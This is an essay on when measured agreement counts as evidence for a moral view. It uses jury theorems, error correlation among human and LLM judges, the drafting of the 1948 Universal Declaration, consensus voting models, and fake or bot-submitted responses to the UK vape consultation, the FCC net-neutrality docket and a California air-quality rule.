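# Manufactured consensus and moral convergence: when measured agreement is not earned

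## What agreement can show about a moral view

People often cite agreement as evidence that a moral view is a good one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the agreement came about. A government points to the results of a public consultation, a campaign group to a poll, and a technology company to the share of users who approved a statement. Such figures are appealing because no laboratory test can settle a moral question, and a large majority looks like a substitute.

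Suppose two groups of a hundred people consider the claim that keeping hens in cages is wrong. One group spends a weekend hearing from farmers, vets, animal welfare campaigners and people on tight food budgets, and questions each of them before voting in secret. The other group watches a film by a campaign against cages and then votes. In each group 80 people say yes. A newspaper could print either result under the same headline, but only the weekend group had a chance to find out what was wrong with the claim. Some survey researchers now build this difference into their experiments. In a 2025 study of American support for using nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino set hawkish and dovish arguments in direct competition instead of testing each in isolation, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an article from CISAC, a security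 research centre at Stanford.

The 80% is an agreement measure, a number that people use to report how far a group agrees, such as a poll majority, an approval score or a consultation tally. The simplest agreement measure is the endorsement rate, the share of those asked who say they accept a statement. Moral convergence happens when people who began with different moral views come to hold the same one. An endorsement rate of 80% can occur without any convergence if the same people held the view from the start.

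People reach earned agreement by responding to relevant reasons and experience, so it counts in favour of the view. Engineered agreement, real or apparent, comes from a process that would have produced it whatever the merits of the view. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The film-makers may believe all the claims in their film, and the organisers may have run out of time to invite a farmer.

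### Saying, believing and having reason to believe

A reader can take "80% agree" as a claim about what people say, about what they believe, or about what they have good reason to believe. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next.

People sometimes say what they do not believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference. The research group Populace looks for such gaps by comparing public answers with private ones. Weigel's *Todd Rose knows your private opinions* reported in May 2025 that, in one Populace survey, 47% of respondents said publicly that they supported the work of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, while 37% supported it privately.

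Blair, Coppock and Moore (2020) pooled the results of list experiments, a method that lets people reveal a sensitive view without admitting to it. Researchers give half of a sample a list of harmless items and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one, then ask only how many items apply. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view. These estimates typically differed from the answers to direct questions by less than ten points, and in some domains by almost nothing. A ten-point gap could reduce a majority of 80% to 70%, but it could turn a majority of 52% into a minority.

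Some survey answers have no settled belief behind them. Researchers can show this by asking about an issue they made up. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion on such an issue, and people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Respondents worked out what the question probably meant and answered that, rather than answering at random, so a yes can be a sincere answer to a different question from the one asked.

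It is harder to tell from a poll whether people have good reason for what they believe. All 80 people in the film group who voted yes may be sincere and still have no idea whether the farmers have an answer. People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected verdicts and supporting reasons on 500 moral test items from human annotators and from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models often matched the human majority's verdict, but even then their reasons gave different weight to harm, respect, promise-keeping, justice and desert (what people deserve). The study compares people with models, but people could differ from one another in the same way, which would limit how well a shared verdict predicts their views on other cases. Two people who oppose cages, one because hens suffer and the other because small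 farms cannot compete with large ones, will disagree about a large farm that treats its hens well.

### Agreement as evidence

The likelihood ratio gives an exact form to the question of what agreement is worth. It is the probability of the agreement if the view is sound, divided by its probability if the view is unsound:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement, if the view is sound) / P(agreement, if the view is unsound)

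The odds one should give the view after the vote are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the film can win over four-fifths of almost any audience, so that a result like this one had a 90% chance whether or not caging hens is wrong. The ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the vote does not change the odds. Suppose the weekend had a 60% chance of ending in such a vote if the claim is sound and a 20% chance if it is not. The ratio is then 3, and the odds triple. These numbers are invented, and nobody running a real poll knows them precisely, but they show how the groups differ. Fully engineered agreement has a ratio of 1, so the film group's vote is not evidence for or against the view, and caging hens may well be wrong.

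A result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives one reason why the number of people who hold a view can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' chances of being right are independent, then a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Independence here means the degree to which people reached their judgments separately rather than by copying one another or a common source.

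If ten people each judge whether a moral view is sound with 70% accuracy, whichever answer is correct, each says yes to a sound view with probability 0.7 and to an unsound view with probability 0.3. One yes is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the view is sound as if it is unsound. If all ten judge independently and say yes, that result is (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800, times as likely if the view is sound. A sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against the view should now be at about 48 to 1 in favour.

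If nine of the ten voters copy the first, their unanimous vote reflects only one judgment, and the ratio falls back to 2.3 to 1. The sceptic should then move only from 100 to 1 against to about 43 to 1 against. Even a divided vote is stronger evidence than this if the voters are independent. If eight vote yes and two vote no, each no cancels a yes, which leaves a ratio of (0.7/0.3)^6, or about 160 to 1.

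### Voices that are not independent

Real groups lie somewhere between these extremes. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) measures what a second opinion adds to a first by dividing the probability that the second person agrees when the first is right by the probability that the second agrees when the first is wrong. For a guru's blind follower, both probabilities are 1, which gives a ratio of 1, so the follower adds nothing, and neither do a thousand more followers. A disciple who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right, also adds nothing, and the same is true of someone who repeats a rumour regardless of whether it is true.

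Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add weight. The second person may reach the view by a separate route, like another eyewitness or a scientist with an independent experiment. Or they may start from the first person's reasons, look for objections the first person missed, and find that those objections fail. The second way matters for moral questions because people mostly learn their moral views from others. Suppose each of the nine, instead of copying, checks the first person's reasoning separately and goes along with it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Each then contributes a factor of 1.5, and the ten together reach about 90 to 1, which is far below 4,800 but far above 2.3. So, as Goldman argues, a small group of reliable and fairly independent people can outweigh a larger group that takes its opinions from a few leaders.

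A formula from survey statistics turns the same idea into a head count. Averaging n separate measurements divides their random error, measured as variance, by n. If the errors correlate with one another at an average of r, averaging removes less of it, and the n voices are only as informative as this number of independent ones:

effective number of voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r measures how strongly people's errors are correlated. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if everyone always errs on the same questions. Agreement alone does not mean r is high, since people who are careful and right will also agree.

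| Average correlation r | 10 voices count as | 1,000 voices count as | Ceiling for any number of voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If voices have a correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible in most surveys, 1,000 of them count as about ten independent ones. A million would count as hardly more, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind for sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

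Nobody can measure r directly for moral judgments, because there is no answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it on a task that has something close to one. Nine language models from seven developers judged how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. They did this for 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli took the human majority as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Using models from many companies hardly helped, since models from different developers erred together almost as often as models from the same one. A rougher estimate for people put ten human labels at between four and six independent votes.

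These tests concern language rather than morals, and the effective number is less definite than the formula suggests. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) examined a panel of 32 models on similar tasks. The panel counted as about two votes when each answer was simply right or wrong, and as up to 6.5 when the measure was the variety in the models' errors. The formula indicates how badly a raw count misleads, but it would be a mistake to use its output in the likelihood ratio as if it were a number of real people.

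Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other's votes, but they don't make those votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that make people err together without any contact, including the same evidence, the same concepts, and even the same hot and noisy room. If everyone depends on the same evidence, adding voters can improve the verdict only as far as the quality of that evidence allows. A million people judging from the same film would all lack whatever information it left out.

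The weekend group is not independent either. Its members heard the same speakers and one another, so after two days their opinions had more sources in common. Deliberation, meaning organised discussion in which people hear reasons and evidence before they judge, gives up some independence in the hope of making each person a better judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is usually worthwhile because each person ends up drawing on a wider range of sources, but discussion can also spread misleading evidence or set off a cascade behind a bad leader. The case for the weekend group's 80% therefore rests on what its members heard and how they tested it. If four speakers from the same campaign had supplied all the evidence, the group's agreement would have been no more informative than agreement produced by the film.

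### What the argument assumes

All of this arithmetic assumes that a moral judgment can be better or worse, so that "sound" and "unsound" mean something. This assumption is weaker than it may appear, because jury theorems need only a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a standard a society has built for itself would do, if it existed before the vote.

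A reader who rejects moral truth can replace "sound" with "would survive fuller information". Fuller information here means learning the relevant facts, hearing the best objections and listening to the people the matter affects. The ratio then compares how probable the agreement is if these people would still hold the view after doing so with how probable it is if they would not. The calculations stay the same, but "right 70% of the time" now means that a person's present answer matches their better-informed one 70% of the time. The film group's vote remains uninformative, because the film would have produced it in either case. The conclusion now applies only to the group studied, because people who start from different values may reach a different view when better informed.

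The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that ethics could converge in the way that science might, because he thought agreement in the two would have different explanations. In a passage that Hilary Putnam quotes in the Gifford Lectures' *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Williams writes that the contrast does not depend on whether convergence actually occurs. In science, the best explanation of convergence may be that the answer represents how things are. Williams saw no such hope for ethics, at least at a high level of generality, and thought that even if everyone came to agree, something else would explain it. Someone who shares that view still has reason to ask whether a particular agreement came from, say, a weekend of argument or a film.

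### Routes to engineered agreement

The problem gets worse when measured agreement becomes a target. If a high figure brings money, authority or a change in the law, people will raise it by the easiest means available, so high agreement becomes likely whether or not the view is sound.

One way to produce unearned agreement is to add responses from people who don't exist, the problem in the 2023 British consultation on disposable vapes. Selection changes which real people take part and who stays to the end, a question that arises for Ireland's assembly on abortion. Wording can change the answers the same people give on the same matter, as in polls on banning slaughterhouses. Drafting can produce a text that opponents all sign while reading it differently. This may be true of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and of statements from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes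 statements for groups to endorse. Scoring rules determine whose approval counts and for how much, so they are central to Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion, and to Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on the social network X. Persuasion differs from all of these because it changes what people sincerely believe. Chatbots have done this in experiments on moral and political views, and a check for fake accounts or dishonest answers would not detect it.

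## Agreement on a text: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights

On 10 December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Its 30 articles cover subjects from torture to paid holidays, and people have cited it ever since as proof that humanity can agree on moral questions. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, still makes this claim. The editorial in The UNESCO Courier's seventieth-anniversary issue, *Human Rights* (2018), calls the Declaration the first international treaty of ethical values "adopted by humanity as a whole". The Declaration is not a treaty, and hundreds of millions of people under colonial rule had no say in it.

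### How governments wrote it

Some delegates to the UN's founding conference in 1945 wanted a bill of rights in its Charter, but the conference ran out of time. The UN set up a Commission on Human Rights the next year, and Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States became its chair. According to the UN yearbook chapter *Social, Humanitarian and Cultural Questions*, UN staff began by studying drafts from Panama, Chile, Cuba, the American Federation of Labor and the novelist H. G. Wells. They then compiled an outline of rights from these drafts, national constitutions and proposals by commission members.

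In June 1947 the drafters disagreed about whether to write a convention, which would bind the states that accepted it, or a declaration, which would carry moral weight but no legal force. They prepared both. By December many governments were clearly willing to accept a declaration, as long as it came before a convention and did not replace it. In autumn 1948 the Assembly's Third Committee dealt only with the declaration. This made agreement easier, so it is weaker evidence of conviction. But the committee spent 81 meetings on the text and considered 168 amendments, which gave critics ample opportunity to attack it.

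Charles Malik of Lebanon, who chaired the committee, measured agreement for the Assembly by counting votes on the articles. Of 1,233 individual votes, 88.08% were in favour, 3.73% were against and 8.19% were abstentions. Excluding abstentions raises the share in favour to 96%. The level of agreement in the final vote depends just as much on the denominator. The Declaration won 100% of the votes cast for or against, 86% of the 56 states that took part and 83% of the UN's 58 members. Before the final vote, Chile's delegate said that all 58 had agreed.

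### Who abstained and who had no vote

Six of the eight abstentions came from communist governments: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. The Soviet delegate objected that the text did not condemn fascism, protect national minorities or mention the sovereign rights of states, and that its rights were illusory without guarantees. Byelorussia and Ukraine were Soviet republics with UN seats of their own, so a single government decided three of the abstentions.

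South Africa's delegate argued that the Declaration went beyond the rights all countries recognised, and said that barring people from living in a particular area did not harm their dignity. Saudi Arabia's delegate said the text rested largely on Western patterns of culture, which often differed from those of Eastern states.

Egypt had similar worries but voted for the Declaration, which grants the right to marry without any limitation due to religion. Its delegate told the Assembly that almost all Muslim countries restricted marriage between Muslim women and men of other faiths, and that Egypt could not ignore those limits. The United Nations account nonetheless lists the marriage article among those the Assembly adopted unanimously in the article-by-article vote. Anyone reading only the tally would conclude that Egypt had no objection.

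Only four African states took part in the final vote. Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia voted in favour, and South Africa, which denied the vote to most of its own people, abstained. Nigerians, Algerians and Indonesians had no delegates, while the British, French and Dutch governments, which ruled or claimed to rule them, all voted in favour. Colonised peoples also had no vote that day on a change to how the declaration addressed them. The draft contained a separate article applying its rights to the inhabitants of colonies and UN trust territories. Britain argued that this article was unnecessary and proposed replacing it with a sentence in Article 2 that forbids distinctions based on a territory's status. The amendment passed by 29 votes to 17, with ten abstentions, so the principle survived in a less prominent place.

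### The UNESCO inquiry

The vote recorded the positions of governments. Later writers looked for evidence about the world's cultures in an inquiry that UNESCO ran during the drafting. In March and April 1947, its director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, and the philosopher Jacques Havet wrote to thinkers, political leaders and institutions to ask about the philosophical basis of human rights. Havet claimed in 1948 that the replies reflected "nearly all the world's national groups".

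The anthropologist Mark Goodale later searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston to establish what had happened. In The UNESCO Courier, Goodale estimates that UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 surveys and received around sixty replies, a response rate between a third and two-fifths. Some declined on principle. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that the era of general resolutions about liberty was over.

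The replies came from a much narrower range of people than Havet's description suggests. Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, counts 57 submissions, one by a woman. The later belief that replies "poured in" from around the world rests on three replies, from Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar of India and Lo Chung-Shu of China. Huxley had approached Kabir and Puntambekar to extend the inquiry beyond Europe and the Americas. The titles of their essays refer to Islamic and Hindu perspectives, but Goodale reads the essays as attempts to show that a Muslim or a Hindu could support a conventional liberal view of rights. Lo also sat on the committee that evaluated the replies.

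Goodale counts only seven essays, 12% of the total, that clearly supported the form and structure of what became the Declaration. Six were by Americans and one by a Brazilian. Socialist, communist and social democratic critics formed one of the largest groups. Three members of the committee that evaluated the essays, including its chair, the historian E. H. Carr, wrote critical essays themselves. Yet the committee's report presented a set of shared principles. Its main author, the American philosopher Richard McKeon, had written one of the seven supportive essays, and the report closely follows his views.

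The respondents wrote more than a year before the final text existed, so the 12% does not measure endorsement of the Declaration. UNESCO had also asked them about the foundations of rights, where philosophers are most likely to disagree. A socialist who thought natural rights were an eighteenth-century illusion might still have accepted bans on slavery and torture. The inquiry therefore does not show that the world rejected the list of rights, but it also does not support the claim that every culture already held them.

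UNESCO's survey also had little influence on the drafting. When the Commission on Human Rights considered UNESCO's report in December 1947, most members apparently had not known the survey was taking place. They voted eight to four, with one abstention, not to distribute the report. Schabas (2023), in *Codifying the human right to science*, calls UNESCO's contribution to the Declaration insignificant.

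The inquiry owes its reputation to a book UNESCO published in 1949, which contained 30 of the replies. Goodale found 22 more in the archives. Historians rediscovered the inquiry in the late 1990s, when Asian politicians and postcolonial critics were calling human rights a Western export, and it seemed a decisive answer to them. By 2005 almost every reference to the inquiry led back to Mary Ann Glendon's *A World Made New* (2001), which relied mainly on the 1949 book. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, the writers who repeated its account added little to the evidence for it.

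### The anthropologists' objection and the replies to it

The 1949 book did not mention one of the most hostile responses. Melville Herskovits, an American anthropologist, had sent UNESCO a statement arguing, in The UNESCO Courier's summary, that the main difficulty for a world declaration was reconciling individual rights with respect for the ways of different human groups. The American Anthropological Association published a revised version in 1947 as its "Statement on Human Rights". It raised the question of how a declaration could apply to everyone if it expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. That question deserved an answer, but the statement is weak evidence of what anthropologists thought, because Herskovits drafted it and the association's executive board issued it in the association's name.

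One answer is that delegates from smaller and non-Western states helped to write the Declaration. Its first sources included Latin American drafts, and the drafters considered the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, adopted at Bogotá in 1948. Hansa Mehta of India is usually credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. Afghanistan, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey voted yes, so Saudi Arabia did not represent all Muslim countries. However, the delegates were a small and unusual sample of the people they represented, and many had studied at Western universities.

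The later actions of newly independent states provide a stronger answer. In 1960 Asian and African states proposed a declaration against colonial rule, which the General Assembly adopted by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France and the United States. Under the new declaration, all states were to observe the Universal Declaration "faithfully and strictly". In 1963 the founders of the Organisation of African Unity reaffirmed in their charter their adherence to the Universal Declaration's principles.

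These governments represented peoples who had no seat in 1948, and they used the text against some of the powers that had helped to write it. That makes their endorsement more informative than another vote by the original members. It still shows the views of governments rather than peoples, and it committed those governments to little. Ghana, one of the organisation's founders, was holding political opponents without trial at the time.

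### Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

In his introduction to UNESCO's 1949 book, the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain describes a meeting of a UNESCO national commission at which someone expressed surprise that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

Delegates to the General Assembly described their agreement in similar terms. France's delegate said that complete agreement on doctrine was impossible but that the states had reached a practical agreement. The Dutch delegate regretted that the text did not trace human rights to God, but the Netherlands voted for it.

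In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of accord an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule or a decision without settling which deeper theory justifies it. A Catholic and a utilitarian can agree to outlaw torture, the Catholic because every person bears the image of God and the utilitarian because the suffering outweighs any gain. John Rawls's overlapping consensus is related but more demanding, since each party must endorse the shared principles as a moral commitment from within its own outlook.

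Agreement can be better evidence when the parties reach it for different reasons. If the Catholic and the utilitarian both reason from Catholic premises, a mistake in those premises misleads them both. If they start from unrelated premises, their errors are more likely to be independent. If each line of reasoning is right 70% of the time, a second independent line raises the likelihood ratio from 2.3 to about 5.4. This gain depends on whether each side reached the rule by its own reasoning. Two governments that trade support for each other's favourite articles can produce the same text without either finding the other's article convincing.

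Sunstein also described people who agree on an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. For example, two people may both favour free speech but disagree about whether to allow a fascist newspaper. Article 29 of the Declaration leaves room for this kind of agreement because it lets the law limit rights for the sake of morals, public order or the common good "in a democratic society". A liberal government and a one-party state that calls itself a people's democracy could both accept that sentence, then disagree about whether it allows the state to close the newspaper. Canada's delegate complained in 1948 that the Declaration's language was often vague and imprecise. Canada had abstained in the committee vote on 6 December but voted yes four days later.

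Delegates who voted for the text did not even agree about what adopting it would do. New Zealand's delegate said that it had only moral force, France's said that it had legal value as a development of the Charter, and Uruguay's expected member states to become obliged to enforce it.

Vague wording can be useful because it lets people cooperate now and leave the hard cases to courts and later negotiators. But the signatures should not be counted as agreement on those cases. Applying the words to the same example shows whether the signatories agree. The Catholic and the utilitarian agree on the rule, despite their different reasons, if both condemn the beating of a particular prisoner. If two governments sign Article 29 and disagree about the newspaper, they have agreed on less than the text suggests. AI-drafted consensus statements can win endorsements by being vague in the same way.

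### How silence becomes assent

The Assembly's roll call at least shows who abstained. Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if no member blocks it. Their records often show only that the proposal passed. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) use game theory to work out what such a record can reveal.

In their model each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. Let h be how much the member favours the proposal, with a negative number for opposition. If nobody else vetoes, the payoffs relative to standing aside are:

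support = h − s

veto = −h − s − v − b − f

Here s is what a member loses by taking a public position, v is the extra loss from a veto, b is what the member gains if any decision passes, and f is the future cooperation the member would lose by vetoing. A member stands aside when neither payoff is above zero. The table uses the paper's illustrative values of 0.5 for s, 0.25 for v and 0.5 for b, and an invented value of 0.4 for f.

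| View of the proposal (h) | Payoff from support | Payoff from veto | What the member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (clearly in favour) | 0.3 | −2.45 | supports |
| 0.3 (mildly in favour) | −0.2 | −1.95 | stands aside |
| −1.0 (opposed) | −1.5 | −0.65 | stands aside |
| −1.5 (more strongly opposed) | −2.0 | −0.15 | stands aside |
| −2.0 (most strongly opposed) | −2.5 | 0.35 | vetoes |

Three members with very different views all stand aside. The member at −1.5 does so only to protect future cooperation, and would veto if f fell below 0.25. A proposal can therefore pass without any member actively supporting it.

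van Elteren and Kleshnina use the term apparent consensus for any decision that passes with at least one member standing aside. Where the records are incomplete, they show how to put limits on its share. Of M passed decisions, let D be the number with a documented member standing aside and E the number with documented support from every member who responded. The share of apparent consensus then lies between D/M and 1 − E/M. Suppose a body has passed 20 decisions, with a documented member standing aside on four and documented support from everyone on six. At least 4/20, or 20%, are apparent consensus. The records do not settle the other ten, and if members stood aside on all of those too, the share would be 14/20, or 70%. If the minutes record only that all 20 passed, the share could be anything from zero to 100%.

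The 1948 vote differs from the model because no state had a veto. The eight states that abstained could not have stopped the Declaration by voting against it, and voting no would have put a government on record as opposing human rights. The absence of votes against is therefore a poor guide to the extent of opposition, and the speeches are a better one. If the Assembly had decided by consensus and published only the outcome, the result would not have shown the objections of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

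Requiring consensus also affects which proposals pass. In the model, a proposer who faces a veto can ask for less until the least willing member lets the proposal through. If four members would accept a 50% cut in fishing and the fifth would accept only 5%, the group can agree on 5%. The record would look the same if all five had wanted 5%.

Frequent agreement need not be stable. The researchers trained pairs of simple learning programs to play a repeated version of the game for two million rounds. In one setting, where another round was almost certain to follow, proposals passed in 95.1% of the final rounds. But only 0.3% of pairs had learned rules that neither program could gain by abandoning at any point in the game. When the programs started with optimistic expectations, agreement was less frequent, at 76.6%, but 38% to 39% of pairs had learned rules that were stable in this sense. The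 settings do not represent any real institution, so these figures show only that more frequent agreement can be less stable.

The study's real case is the meetings at which governments manage Antarctica by consensus. Of 276 proposals to revise existing arrangements, 80% led to a formal decision at the meeting where a government submitted them, compared with 38% of 90 proposals for new arrangements. Much of this gap may reflect delay, since in a narrower sample 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals succeeded within two meetings. Many revisions were also scheduled reviews. Even so, a count of decisions can look good because members keep renewing what they have already accepted. In 2025, for example, China co-sponsored a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while it continued to oppose special protection for the species.

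Some of the decisions have had no legal effect. The governments adopted measures on tourism insurance in 2004 and liability for environmental damage in 2005, both by consensus. More than twenty years later, neither is in force because too few of those governments have finished approving them.

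## Fake respondents: the 2023 British consultation on disposable vapes

Online consultations, unlike the 1948 vote by governments, can count respondents who don't exist, because anyone can usually fill in the form without proving who they are. When the British government consulted the public on smoking and vaping in 2023, it concluded that computer programs had sent about three-quarters of the responses.

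The consultation ran for eight weeks from 12 October. Its main proposal was that nobody born on or after 1 January 2009 should ever be able to buy tobacco legally. It also covered vape flavours, packaging and displays, and disposable vapes, which are cheap, hard to recycle and popular with teenagers. The form, set out in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), had tick-box questions followed by optional spaces for reasons and evidence. Ministers promised to weigh that evidence and the international research along with the responses, so this was not a referendum. But the government also published a percentage for each question, which is easy to quote as the public's verdict.

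### One form, two majorities

According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the health department received 118,756 responses and classed 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots, programs that submit forms automatically. It analysed the other 27,921. Among those who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions, 18% did not and 2.4% did not know. A smaller majority, 69%, thought the restrictions should take the form of a ban.

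Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath calculated what the department would have found if it had counted every response, and published the result in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), they found that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions. This false majority would have been about as large as the real one, so its size would not have shown that it was false.

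The department says that the fraudulent responses did not match the path a person takes when completing the form by hand. Many were duplicates, and they arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses. Data that Maani and Gilmore obtained under freedom of information law show that all but two of the 90,835 responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. None contained any free text. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) notes that almost all of the responses concentrated on that one policy question, so they would have had little effect on the results for tobacco.

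Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification. The department refused their request for all the responses because of the cost, then refused a narrower request, citing legal exemptions for the technical and demographic data. The researchers eventually received the answers in the flagged responses, but not the technical records that would show where they came from.

The published figures can be used to estimate how many responses the department would have to have flagged wrongly for its majority to disappear. Respondents could skip questions, and the two sets of percentages imply that about 26,700 of the 27,921 accepted respondents answered this one. The table shows the result if some of the flagged responses came from real people who opposed restrictions.

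| Share of flagged responses that were genuine | For restrictions | Against restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 10% | 59% | 39% |
| 18% | 49% | 49% |
| 50% | 29% | 70% |
| 100% | 18% | 81% |

There is still a majority for restrictions unless more than about 18% of the flagged responses, or some 16,400, were genuine. An error that large seems unlikely, given how uniform the responses were, but the published evidence does not rule it out. A campaign website that forwarded real people's answers could also produce thousands of identical responses from a few addresses. Only the withheld records could show how many of the flagged responses were genuine.

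By the same arithmetic, about 16,400 undetected fakes would have produced a tie, and this campaign sent more than five times as many. A smaller, less repetitive campaign might have gone unnoticed, so the department's 27,921 accepted responses may include some fakes.

Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and they cite the tobacco industry's record of organising mass submissions. But they write that the information they received does not allow them to attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship". Of the respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry and answered this question, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. The form did not ask about links to the vaping industry.

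Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, told doctors that AI bots had created the responses, and The Guardian also attributed them to AI. Maani and Gilmore call the responses automated but do not say what technology produced them, and ticking the same boxes thousands of times does not require AI.

Even without knowing who sent them, the department was right to give the responses no weight because, like the film group's vote on caged hens, they would have been the same whatever the policy's merits. The 79.6% figure is also limited because it comes from people who chose to take part. Only 45 respondents said they were 13 or 14 years old, although the policy was largely about children. The ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025.

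### Real names on messages nobody sent

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. A trade association that openly collects signatures from its members is lobbying, not astroturfing, and readers can discount the signatures accordingly.

The largest documented case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

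Two campaigns produced most of the fake comments. Broadband companies funded one, which submitted more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, often with prizes or gift cards, but most of the firms invented the consent and attached comments to real people's names and addresses. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. In the other campaign, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. Taken together, the two campaigns' comments suggested a divided public, with 52% for repeal and 48% against, but neither figure measured public opinion.

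Fake comments under real names, unlike those under invented names, harm real people by attributing to them views they may oppose. Those people may not learn of the comments until an official replies. The comments are also harder to dismiss, because a check against an address list or an electoral roll will confirm that the person exists.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, faced this difficulty in June 2025. It was considering rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid fees on gas appliances, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most of its proposals attract fewer than ten comments. The board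 rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

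The agency's staff had grown suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages claiming to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own staff had written. Staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

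Those three denials are serious, but they do not show that 60% of the comments were fake. Even if the five people had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share who would deny writing would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because people who learn that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply than people who remember sending a letter, or may mistake the agency's email for a scam and delete it. The agency said it could not draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

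CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign, although the company offers it for personalising messages. He said the firm had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates, and the two confirmations are consistent with that. But his denial is about how CiviClick wrote the messages, which matters less than whether the people named on them had agreed to send anything.

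In March 2026 a group of elected officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case around that time.

It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and the result would have been reversed if two members had voted the other way. But the board was under other pressure, and some of the opposition was plainly real. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. About 250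 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances.

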